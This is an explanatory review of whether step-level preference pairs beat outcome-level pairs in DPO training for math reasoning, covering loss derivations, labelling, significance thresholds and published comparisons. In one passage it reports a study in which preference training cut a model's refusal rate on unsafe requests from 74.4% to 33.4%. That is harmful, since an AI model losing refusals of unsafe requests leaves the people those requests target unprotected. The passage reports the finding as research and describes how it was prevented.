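# Do step-level preference pairs beat outcome-level pairs in mathematical reasoning? The evidence

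## The two kinds of preference pair and how they are compared

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the model more likely to write the chosen response and less likely to write the rejected one. For mathematics, researchers build these pairs at two levels. An outcome-level pair compares a whole solution that has the right final answer with one that has a wrong answer. A step-level pair compares two continuations of the same unfinished solution, so the comparison falls near the place where one of them goes wrong.

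Outcome-level pairs are easy to make, because an answer key is enough to sort solutions into right and wrong. Step-level pairs need a person or a procedure to judge the reasoning steps. Three groups argued in mid-2024 that the extra work is worthwhile: Lai, Tian and colleagues in *Step-DPO*, Chen, Liao and colleagues in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, and Lu, Zhou and colleagues in *Step-Controlled DPO*. Most of their experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the largest had 72 billion. All of these models were much weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

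### Worked solutions first, preferences second

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how models moved from predicting an answer directly to writing chain-of-thought solutions, which set out intermediate steps before the answer. Research groups define a step differently. Lai and colleagues prompt the model to begin every step with a label such as "Step 1:". In Chen and colleagues' format, a typical step contains some analysis, a snippet of Python code and the code's output.

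Before any preference training, developers usually fine-tune the model on worked solutions. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is a problem, y is a worked solution of |y| tokens, y_t is its t-th token, and y_{<t} denotes the tokens before it. The model's parameters are θ, and π_θ is the probability the model assigns. Training raises the probability of each token in the worked solution, given everything before it. Lai and colleagues used 299,000 such solutions, all with correct final answers. The result is the starting model for the preference stage. It has been trained to imitate good solutions, but this objective gives it no information about what a bad one looks like.

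Direct preference optimization, or DPO, supplies the bad ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))\big)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

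The prompt is x, the chosen output is y_w and the rejected output is y_l. The model being trained is π_θ, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The quantity Δ(y) measures how much training has changed the probability of an output y. It is positive if y has become more likely and negative if y has become less likely. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the data, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

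At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 for both outputs and the loss is −log σ(0), about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.5 (the value Lai and colleagues used for their 72-billion-parameter model). The input to σ is now 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2), about 0.69, so σ is two thirds and the loss drops to about 0.41. The weight on the pair's gradient also shrinks as the model learns to order the pair correctly, here from one half to one third.

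Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each output has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of one output being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. They then look for the model that maximises reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference model. For that model, r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), where Z(x) is a normalising sum that is impractical to compute. Because Z depends only on the prompt x, it cancels from the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. This also holds when the prompt is a problem followed by the first few lines of a solution, and step-level training relies on that.

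### One problem, three pairs

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical grade-school problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells in all. If each clip costs 2 dollars and the question is how much money she takes in, the solution is a step longer and the right answer is 144 dollars. Here are three preference pairs for this version.

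| Pair | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-level | The problem | Over both months she sells 1.5 × 48 = 72 clips. 72 × 2 = 144. Answer: 144. | In May she sells 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips. In all, 48 + 24 = 62. 62 × 2 = 124. Answer: 124. |
| Step-level, cut off after one step | The problem, then "In May she sells 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips." | In all, 48 + 24 = 72. | In all, 48 + 24 = 62. |
| Step-level, running to the final answer | The problem, then "In May she sells 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips." | In all, 48 + 24 = 72. 72 × 2 = 144. Answer: 144. | In all, 48 + 24 = 62. 62 × 2 = 124. Answer: 124. |

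In the outcome-level pair, the rejected solution begins with a correct sentence about May. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution, including that sentence. Lai and colleagues mainly object that most wrong solutions start out right, so rejecting them whole adds noise. The chosen solution also takes a different route to the total, so the pair teaches a preference between routes as well as between right and wrong sums. Neither effect is necessarily harmful on average, since the correct sentence about May will also appear in many chosen solutions, but whether the noise averages out over thousands of pairs is an empirical question.

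Lai and colleagues use the pair that stops after one step. Their loss is the DPO loss with the correct opening steps, s_1 to s_(k−1), appended to the prompt x, a correct k-th step as y_w and the incorrect one as y_l. *GPO* (2025) generalizes this to two continuations that the reference model samples from the same partial solution.

Lu and colleagues use pairs in which the rejected output continues past the mistake to a final answer. They take a solution with a correct final answer, cut it at a random step, and let the model continue from there at a raised temperature, which makes sampling more random. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step to at most 1.4, because a sudden jump to a high value produced garbled text instead of reasoning mistakes. They repeat this until a continuation ends in a wrong answer, and that continuation becomes the rejected output. The mistake therefore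 lies somewhere after the cut, though not always in the next step. The rejected output also includes every step after the mistake, even correct arithmetic on a wrong number, such as 62 × 2 = 124.

Lu and colleagues apply the loss only to the text after the cut, which is mathematically equivalent to applying DPO to the full solutions. The log-probability of a full solution is the log-probability of its opening plus that of the remainder given the opening. DPO compares two solutions by subtracting one log-probability from the other, so when they share an opening word for word, its term cancels. A step-level pair therefore differs from an outcome-level pair in its data, not its loss. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes Step-DPO as closer to a method of data construction than to a new training objective.

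Published methods do not always fit neatly into these two types. Chen and colleagues describe their pairs as differing only in the last step, but the procedure in their appendix is looser. For each chosen partial solution, it looks for four rejected outputs: two partial solutions with the same opening, one of equal length with a different opening, and one complete but wrong solution of a different length. If it finds all four, half of them do not have exactly the same opening as the chosen one.

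### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to label steps is to have a human or a stronger model read the working. Lai and colleagues ran the starting model on problems with known answers, kept the solutions that ended wrong, and had a person or OpenAI's GPT-4 check each step in order until the first error. That step became the rejected one. To find a chosen step, they had the starting model continue from the correct steps before the error, kept the completions that reached the right answer, and took the first new step from one of them. A bad step can still lead to a right answer, so they allow for a further check of the chosen steps, also by hand or by GPT-4. Steps can also be labelled without a reader by using rollouts, which are completions sampled from a partial solution to see where it ends up. Xu and colleagues score a step by the fraction of its rollouts that reach the right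 answer, so a step with six successes in eight rollouts scores 0.75. This takes a lot of computation because several completions must be sampled for every step of every solution.

Tree search applies the same idea more systematically. Chen and colleagues grow a tree of partial solutions with five candidate next steps at each node. They score a finished solution +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, then average those scores back along the branch to give each step a value. When two next steps follow the same opening, the one with the higher value becomes the chosen step. A process reward model is trained to score each step, so it can score new solutions without new rollouts. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains one on labels that mark a step as correct when it is consistent with the right answer across at least eight completions sampled from that point.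 To save much more computation, Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step in a solution by whether its final answer is right. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish correctness labels, which record whether a step is sound, from value labels, which record how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A true but useless remark, for example, is correct but has little value. Human and GPT-4 checks are meant to measure correctness, while rollouts and tree search measure value.

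Outcome-level labels need only the answer key, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty working. Lu and colleagues checked 87 solutions with correct final answers by hand and found errors in 2 of the 369 steps. This is reassuring for easy and medium problems with a single numerical answer, but the sample was small and came from one model, and Lu and colleagues had already removed solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies".

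### What a fair test looks like

In a matched comparison, researchers take two copies of one starting model, train one on outcome-level pairs and the other on step-level pairs, and give both the same test. It is hard to keep everything else equal. Five thousand pairs of whole solutions contain far more text than five thousand pairs of single steps. GPT-4 may have helped produce only one of the two sets. A value of β or a learning rate that suits one kind of pair may work badly for the other, and researchers tend to tune the method they invented. Lu and colleagues' step-level training set also contains roughly 13,000 outcome-level pairs, so their experiment measures the effect of adding step-level pairs to outcome-level ones, not of replacing one with the other.

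Four test sets recur in this literature, and all of them score a solution by its final answer alone.

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems whose standard solutions take two to eight calculations. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected about 8,500 of them because even the largest models of the time struggled with such problems. The test set contains 1,319 of these. MATH has 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The training pairs usually come from the training portions of these two datasets, so the test problems resemble those the models were trained on.

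The other two sets are less familiar and much smaller. OCWCourses has 272 undergraduate problems in mathematics, science and engineering. GaoKao2023, named after the Chinese college entrance examination, has 385 problems. Xu and colleagues describe it as an English translation of that examination, but Chen and colleagues say its sources also include two American tests from 2023.

The two main test sets, GSM8K and MATH, are now too easy to measure much of the effect of preference training on the strongest models. In June 2024, Lai and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.8% on GSM8K and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 95.0%, which left almost no room for improvement. MATH still had room then, with GPT-4o at 76.6%. The best evidence of later progress is indirect and comes from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest much harder than MATH. Lai and colleagues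 reported that GPT-4o solved 2 of its 30 problems, and in June 2025 Wang and colleagues reported a score of 83.9% for xAI's Grok 3 Beta. A model that strong very probably scores near the maximum on MATH too. Both sets still leave room for improvement in the 7-billion-parameter models used in most of the comparisons, several of which start a little above 50% on MATH and between 86% and 88% on GSM8K.

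### How large a gap has to be

A test set is a sample of the problems it might have contained, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a model with accuracy p on n problems, the standard error, the typical size of that chance variation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 55% accuracy on MATH, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 5000), or about 0.7 percentage points. At 88% on GSM8K, it is about 0.9 points. On the two small sets it usually exceeds 2 points, but it is smaller when scores are very low (1.5 points at 7% on OCWCourses). One problem on OCWCourses is worth almost 0.4 points.

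The gap between two models' scores is uncertain because both scores are. If the models had been tested on separate samples of problems, the standard error of the gap would be √2 times that of one score, or about 1.0 point on MATH. By convention, a gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as statistically significant.

But both models are tested on the same problems, which makes the gap between their scores much easier to measure. An unusually hard batch of problems lowers both scores and leaves the gap roughly unchanged. Only the problems that one model solves and the other misses help show which model is better. If these make up a fraction d of the n test problems, the standard error of the gap is approximately √(d/n). Two unrelated models at 55% would disagree on about half of MATH, which gives the 1.0 point above. Two models trained from the same starting model should agree far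 more often, so the standard error should be smaller.

Suppose the two models disagree on 10% of MATH, which is 500 problems, and one leads by a single point. The leading model then solves 275 of those 500 problems and the other solves 225, a difference of 50. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √500, or 22 problems, so the lead is probably real. The last column of the table applies the same 10% assumption to all four sets.

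| Test set | Problems | Assumed score | Standard error of one score | Gap needed, separate samples | Gap needed, same problems, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 55% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GaoKao2023 | 385 | 45% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| OCWCourses | 272 | 30% | 2.8 | 7.7 | 3.8 |

The 10% is only an illustration. Results tables in this field generally give each model's total score but not how often two models disagree, so readers can rarely do the tighter calculation and have to assume the true threshold lies between the last two columns.

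The tighter threshold accounts for chance in the choice of problems, but not for variation between training runs with different random seeds or for differences in how laboratories prompt and grade. When Xu and colleagues tested the starting models that Lai and colleagues had released, one scored 53.9% on MATH and another 51.7%, where Lai and colleagues had reported 54.8% and 52.9%. Preference training played no part in these differences. Many of the gaps between step-level and outcome-level pairs are about the same size. In Lai and colleagues' own matched comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, for example, step-level pairs scored 0.8 points higher on MATH.

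## What theory predicts about step-level pairs

Many of the measured gaps are about as large as the noise, so it helps to work out what the DPO formula implies before looking at more results.

The case for step-level pairs is an argument about credit assignment, which means working out how much each part of a solution contributed to its final result. Outcome-level training penalises the correct early steps of a wrong solution along with its mistake. Lai and colleagues compare their method to a teacher who points to the specific mistake instead of dismissing the answer. Xu and colleagues derive the same objection to outcome-level training from the gradient of the DPO loss. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, add that outcome-level training also makes any wrong or irrelevant step in a chosen solution more likely.

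Reinforcement learning gives an exact way to state the complaint. Let V be the model's chance of reaching the right answer from a given point in a solution. Suppose the model solves the clip problem half the time, so V starts at 0.5. The correct sentence about May raises V to 0.55, and the wrong sum, 48 + 24 = 62, lowers it to 0. Each step should get credit equal to the change it makes in V, so the May sentence gets +0.05 and the wrong sum −0.55. The credits always add up to the result (1 or 0) minus the starting value, here 0 − 0.5. *OPPO* (2026) contrasts this allocation with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives every token in a solution the same credit, and notes that equal credits spread the variance of the result over every position. DPO on whole solutions is a different algorithm, but it also treats all tokens alike.

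It is less clear whether models trained this way fail to locate errors. *From r to Q* (2024) describes a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on whole answers. Its researchers scored each token by how much training had changed its probability, and the tokens in two false statements stood out. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly uniform scores in a similar display, although DPO did give several wrong tokens lower scores. Each display covers a single pair of answers. Lai and colleagues report that their outcome-level models were poor at telling chosen from rejected outputs on a validation set, and that the gap in reward between the two soon stopped growing.

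### Identical openings cancel

The credit-assignment argument has a limit, which shows up when the quantity inside the DPO loss is written token by token. Call that quantity the margin, M:

$$M = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \delta_t(y_w) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \delta_t(y_l), \qquad \delta_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each δ_t is the change in the log-probability of one token since training began, and it depends only on that token and the text before it. When two solutions share an opening, as in Lu and colleagues' pairs, the opening's terms cancel, and so do their gradients. Training therefore does not directly raise or lower the probability of a shared opening.

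Invented numbers for the clip problem illustrate the difference. Partway through training, the two sentences after the opening have changed by +0.4 and +0.1 in the chosen solution and by −0.5 and −0.1 in the rejected one. The table shows the effect on M when the correct May sentence also falls by 0.2. In the last two rows, the chosen solution takes the other route (1.5 × 48 = 72, then 72 × 2 = 144) and has no May sentence.

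| Openings | Change in the May sentence | Chosen total | Rejected total | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Same | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Different | 0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Different | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.3 |

When both solutions share an opening, making the correct sentence less likely does not lower the loss. When the openings differ, it raises M to 1.3 and lowers the loss from 0.46 to 0.42 (at β = 0.5), so training does make that sentence less likely. The objection therefore applies to solutions that the model wrote separately but not to solutions that branch from a common opening. However, every token depends on the same parameters, so an update aimed at later tokens can still change the probability of the opening indirectly.

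A pair in the style of Lai and colleagues is therefore an outcome-level pair whose two solutions share an opening and are cut off one step later. Because the opening is shared, training does not penalize its correct steps. The cut removes the steps that follow the mistake, but it also removes 72 × 2 = 144 from the chosen solution, so the pair does not train the model to finish the problem.

In most of their experiments, Setlur and colleagues cut the wrong solution short but don't pair it with a correct solution that shares its opening. They estimate the model's chance of success after each step of the wrong solution and cut it at the step where that chance is lowest. The truncated solution is the rejected output, and a complete correct solution is the chosen one. Because the two usually begin differently, training still lowers the probability of the correct steps before the cut. These pairs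 nevertheless beat standard outcome-level pairs in their experiments, so the gain cannot come from protecting correct early steps.

### Noise that averages out

The analysis below uses the DPO formula, not experimental results, to work out how much harm the pressure on correct steps does when the openings differ.

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability a, and a researcher forms each pair by drawing one right and one wrong solution independently from the model. A particular first sentence opens a fraction f of all its solutions, and solutions that open this way succeed with probability a_s. The sentence then opens a fraction f·a_s/a of the right solutions and f(1 − a_s)/(1 − a) of the wrong ones. DPO pushes the sentence up whenever it opens the chosen solution and down whenever it opens the rejected one. At the start of training every pair carries equal weight, so the average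 net push is proportional to

$$\frac{f a_s}{a} - \frac{f(1-a_s)}{1-a} = \frac{f\,(a_s - a)}{a(1-a)}$$

The difference a_s − a is the sentence's advantage, the amount by which it raises the chance of success. The average push is positive whenever the advantage is positive, so outcome-level pairs assign credit in the right direction on average, even without step labels. The result extends to later steps. For a given problem, the average gradient from outcome-level pairs at the start of training is a positive multiple of the gradient of the model's success rate.

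Individual pairs are much less reliable. With a = 0.5, f = 0.6 and a_s = 0.55, the May sentence opens 66% of right solutions and 54% of wrong ones, for an average push of +0.12. Training pushes the sentence down in the 18% of pairs where it opens only the rejected solution, and up in the 30% where it opens only the chosen one. The standard deviation for one pair is about 0.69, almost six times the average. Over n pairs the error in the average is 0.69/√n, which is 0.07 for 100 pairs and 0.007 for 10,000. The upward push is clearly distinguishable from chance only after roughly 130 pairs.

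A shared opening removes this noise even from a single pair. The derivation therefore predicts that step-level pairs help by lowering variance, and that their advantage over outcome-level pairs shrinks as the data grow. No training set has thousands of pairs for one problem, so the noise has to average out across problems. That works only to the extent that the model treats halving a number in one problem like halving a number in another.

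The pairs in real datasets are also less independent than the derivation assumes. Xu and colleagues, for example, make 16 pairs from only eight solutions by matching each of four right ones with each of four wrong ones. The pairs also stop carrying equal weight after the first updates. Where the solutions come from matters more. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, the results of outcome-level training stayed roughly flat as they added problems and did not catch up. They attribute this to arbitrary pairing, which they say gives steps the wrong credit. Another possible reason is that the chosen solution could come from GPT-4 or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the rejected one came from the smaller model in training. A correct sentence in the smaller model's usual style would then appear mostly in rejected solutions, and adding data would not correct that imbalance.

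### A theorem about step-level DPO

*GPO* contains the most direct theoretical result for step-level pairs, a theorem whose proof follows an earlier one by Setlur and colleagues. It concerns DPO on pairs of next steps that share an opening, with labels that depend on each step's advantage. The model that minimises the DPO loss on such pairs also maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{A(x, y_{<i};\, y_i)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

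where y_i is now the i-th step, A is its advantage, and the average runs over solutions that the reference model writes. This objective is known as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. It amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own solutions while giving each step a weight that grows with its advantage.

DPO's optimal model multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Replacing the reward with the advantage proves the theorem. For example, suppose the reference model writes "48 + 24 = 72" with probability 0.7 and "48 + 24 = 62" with probability 0.3, then succeeds 90% of the time after the right sum and never after the wrong one. Its chance of success before the sum is 0.63, so the advantages are +0.27 and −0.63. With β = 0.5, the optimal model multiplies the two probabilities by about 1.72 and 0.28 and, after rescaling,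 writes the right sum 93% of the time.

*GPO* compares this result with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't prove that step-level pairs beat outcome-level ones. DPO's optimum on whole solutions has a similar form. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, summing the probabilities of all completions shows that the optimal model multiplies a step's reference probability by 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)Q, where Q is the chance of success after that step. In the same example, this model would write the right sum 94% of the time. With unlimited data and ideal labels, the two kinds of pair give almost the same result here, which fits the prediction that they differ mainly in variance.

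The theorem's assumptions are also far from normal practice. The opening and both next steps must come from the reference model, and the advantages must be exact. The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better step wins with a probability that depends on the difference in advantage. For the two sums above, that probability is σ(0.9), or 71%, so 29% of the pairs would have to mark the wrong sum as chosen. In practice, researchers always choose the step they judge better. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no finite optimum, and the result depends on when training stops. *GPO* applies the theorem only to a "conceptual variant" of its method. The procedure used in its experiments continues a solution from its critical step to one correct and one incorrect final answer, then applies ordinary DPO.

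### When the chosen answer also becomes less likely

For a given pair, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected outputs. The loss therefore falls by the same amount whether training doubles the chosen output's probability and halves the rejected one's, or halves the chosen output's probability and cuts the rejected one's to an eighth. In the second case, the model becomes less likely to write the correct solution.

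Pal and colleagues raised this problem in their 2024 paper on the Smaug models, which introduced DPO-Positive. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that they linked the fall in the chosen output's likelihood to pairs with a low edit distance, where a few changes turn one text into the other. DPO-Positive adds a term to the loss that favours keeping the chosen output likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity between the two responses as an important cause, and reports that the fall occurs on test data too.

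Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single prompt and one-token responses. They trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

In their explanation, a model scores each possible next token by how well that token's vector lines up with the model's current internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. When the two vectors are similar, subtracting them removes most of what they share, and the remainder may line up better with a third token's vector than with the chosen one's. Suppose the chosen token "72" has a probability of 60%, the rejected token "62" has 30% and "82" has 10%, and an update raises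 their scores by 1, 0 and 3. The new probabilities are about 41%, 8% and 51%. The loss has fallen because the chosen number went from twice as likely as the rejected one to more than five times as likely, but 82 is now the most likely answer.

This objection is serious for step-level pairs. A shared opening cancels out of M, so the loss does not penalize a correct opening, but it does nothing to keep that opening likely either. In the table above, M was 1.1 whether or not the May sentence had lost probability. Separately written pairs at least raise the probability of the chosen solution's opening. The cancellation also continues into the step itself. If the two steps are "In all, 48 + 24 = 72" and "In all, 48 + 24 = 62", everything before the result cancels, which leaves something close to a one-token pair with a long prompt, the setting in which Razin and colleagues found the effect in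 every run.

They did not find that edit distance predicts the damage, however. From UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat responses, they took groups of 512 pairs at five levels of similarity and trained a model on each group separately. When they ranked pairs by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group. A measure they derived from their theory ranked the groups perfectly:

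$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and rejected responses, and higher scores went with larger falls. Two nearly identical steps would score close to zero, while unrelated responses of equal length would typically score well below it. The measure therefore gives no reason to think near-copies are safe. UltraFeedback probably contains few pairs as alike as two steps that differ in a single number, so the test does little to settle Pal and colleagues' concern about such pairs.

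The harm depends on where the probability goes. If it moves to another correct way of writing the step, nothing is lost. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may often be harmless, since preference training has improved many models. But when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall.

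For mathematics, this suggests that two step-level datasets of the same size could behave quite differently. The two responses in a pair differ more when they continue to a final answer than when they stop after one step, and a chosen step with fresh wording is safer than a corrected copy of the rejected one. Setlur and colleagues also followed Pal and colleagues in pairing the right and wrong solutions with the highest edit distance. This worked better than standard pairing but worse than their own truncated pairs. Most of those truncated pairs also began differently, so the comparison does not show that near-identical pairs are safe. Researchers can check for the problem by tracking the average log-probability of the chosen steps during training.

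### What a rollout label measures

In all of these results, advantage refers to a particular model's chance of reaching the right answer. A label from rollouts estimates that chance, so it depends on the model as well as the step. Suppose a valid but difficult substitution leads to the right answer in two of eight rollouts, because the model usually makes algebra mistakes afterwards, and an unjustified guess leads to it in five of eight. The rollout labels would make the guess the chosen step. A stronger model that handled the algebra reliably could reverse the label for the same pair.

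Step values also depend on how rollouts are run. Setlur and colleagues score steps by the best of five attempts to make the estimates less noisy. A step that succeeds in 20% of single attempts then gets a value of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. *GPO* uses four rollouts per step by default. If two steps have true success rates of 60% and 40%, four rollouts of each will put the worse step ahead about 17% of the time and produce a tie about 23% of the time.

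Rollouts can still expose faulty reasoning when the fault often leads to a wrong answer. Setlur and colleagues give the example of Betty, who has half the price of a 100-dollar wallet and receives 45 dollars from her family. The model's solution wrongly gives the total she needs as 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, then halves 100 to get 50 and concludes that she is 5 dollars short. That answer matches the answer key, but the false step had a low estimated advantage.

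The method fails when the model has learned to succeed despite the fault. If most rollouts contain the faulty step and still end correctly, the step's estimated advantage is high. Training then makes the step more common, which raises the estimate further. Setlur and colleagues warn of a downward spiral. They saw a related failure in an artificial task, finding a path through a star-shaped graph. Step-level training helped a lightly trained model but did nothing for one that had already memorised its training examples, because the estimates no longer singled out the critical step.

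Training on rollout labels and training on an answer key both optimize for right answers, so the expected benefit of rollout labels is less noise. A person or a stronger model reading the working can judge whether a step is logically correct, which can't be determined from an answer key alone. If those judgements are accurate, the resulting improvement in step validity need not shrink as the dataset grows.

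## Comparisons run by the methods' own authors

If step-level pairs help mainly by reducing noise, they should beat outcome-level pairs by a modest amount when there are thousands of each. In 2024, four groups published tests of their own step-level methods against outcome-level pairs. In their main comparisons on GSM8K and MATH, models trained on step-level pairs always scored higher, by 0.3 to 3.6 percentage points. It is hard to say how much of that lead came from the pairs, because every comparison also changed something else.

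### Equal numbers of pairs

Lai and colleagues ran the simplest comparison. They fine-tuned two models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, then trained one copy of each on 5,000 outcome-level pairs and another on 5,000 step-level pairs. The smaller model scored 54.8% on MATH before preference training, 55.0% after outcome-level training and 55.8% after step-level training. The larger model's three scores were 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%. Step-level training's leads over outcome-level training amount to 40 and 80 of the 5,000 test problems. With 10,000 step-level pairs, the smaller model stayed at 55.8% and the larger one reached 64.7%.

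Both kinds of training used the same number of pairs and the same starting model, but only the step-level pairs relied on a person or GPT-4 to read the working. The main text does not describe how Lai and colleagues built the outcome-level pairs. The comparison is fairly clean if the model in training wrote both solutions in each pair. But if the chosen solutions came from the fine-tuning data, which a different model (DeepSeekMath) had written, the outcome-level baseline had a disadvantage unrelated to whether pairs compare steps or whole solutions. The main text also does not mention tuning the settings separately for outcome-level pairs. At the settings it gives for step-level training of the smaller model, 5,000 pairs amount to only about 310 updates.

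Lu and colleagues used more data and described their control better. They started from three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. They fine-tuned the first on 81,000 solutions that mix text with Python code, and the second, MathCoder-Mistral-7B, on 80,000 solutions from a public dataset. Other researchers had already fine-tuned the third, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, on 395,000 plain-language solutions. Lu and colleagues then trained each model on about 12,000 outcome-level pairs and 17,000 to 19,000 step-level pairs.

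Lu and colleagues trained each model on two sets of about 30,000 pairs. One combined 12,000 outcome-level pairs with about 18,000 step-level pairs. The other contained only outcome-level pairs, and was made this large because the 12,000 alone would have given the control less than half as much data. The comparison tests only whether, once a model has 12,000 outcome-level pairs, the next 18,000 or so help more as step-level or outcome-level pairs. On MATH, training with step-level pairs gave higher scores, by 47.7% to 45.7% for Lu and colleagues' own model, 29.3% to 29.0% for MetaMath and 43.3% to 41.1% for MathCoder. On GSM8K, the leads were 1.1, 0.3 and 2.1 points, in the same order.

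The MathCoder result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the 2.2-point lead on MATH comes from a drop in the control. The model scored 42.9% with only 12,000 outcome-level pairs and 41.1% with the larger outcome-level set. Against the better of those two runs, the lead is 0.4 points. The extra pairs may have led to overfitting, or scores may simply vary by almost 2 points between training runs, in which case the other leads are also in doubt. Lu and colleagues reported no error bars, saying that repeating the training would take too much computation.

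Lu and colleagues' control has the same number of pairs as the step-level set, but its text was sampled differently. For an outcome-level pair, the model writes up to 100 solutions to a problem at a temperature of 1 until it has a right one and a wrong one. For a step-level pair, the model takes the opening of a right solution from an outcome-level pair and writes a new, wrong ending at a higher temperature. The control therefore contains more varied chosen solutions, and the step-level set contains stranger mistakes. In a preliminary test, the starting model's accuracy was roughly stable up to a temperature of 1 and fell above it. Lu and colleagues did not train on outcome-level pairs whose wrong solutions were sampled at the same high temperatures, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the effect comes from the temperature and how much from the shared opening.

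They repeated the experiment on InternLM2-20B, where the leads over the equal-data control were smaller, at 0.6 points on MATH (58.1% vs. 57.5%) and 0.3 on GSM8K (88.5% vs. 88.2%). On three sets of Chinese problems the leads were 0.5, 1.0 and 4.4 points. The 4.4-point lead was on MGSM-zh, where every published score is a multiple of 0.4%. This suggests a test of 250 problems, in which case the lead would be 11 problems.

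Lu and colleagues published a journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Its abstract keeps the 20-billion-parameter model's scores but omits the 2024 abstract's claim that the method consistently improved on outcome-level training across three starting models. This is weak evidence that they changed their minds, since abstracts change for many reasons, but the MetaMath and MathCoder figures would justify removing the claim.

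### A different loss as well as different pairs

Chen and colleagues reported a larger lead, but they changed the training objective along with the pairs. Their starting model, DeepSeekMath-Base-7B fine-tuned on 27,000 worked solutions, scored 77.7% on GSM8K and 56.9% on MATH. Ordinary DPO on outcome-level pairs raised these scores to 78.9% and 57.1%. Their full method raised them to 81.7% and 59.5%, which is 2.8 and 2.4 points higher than ordinary DPO.

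The full method adds a small extra output layer, called a value head, to the language model. It scores a partial solution between −1 and 1 according to how promising it is. For each pair, let v be the value head's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one, and let r = βM be the corresponding difference in reward implied by DPO, where M is the margin defined earlier. With the weights that Chen and colleagues used, the main part of the loss is

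$$-\log \sigma(r) \;+\; 0.25\,\max(0,\; 0.5 - v) \;+\; 0.001\,(r - v)^2$$

The first term is the DPO loss. The second trains the value head to score the chosen output at least 0.5 above the rejected one. The third, a regularisation term, pulls the DPO reward gap towards the value head's gap.

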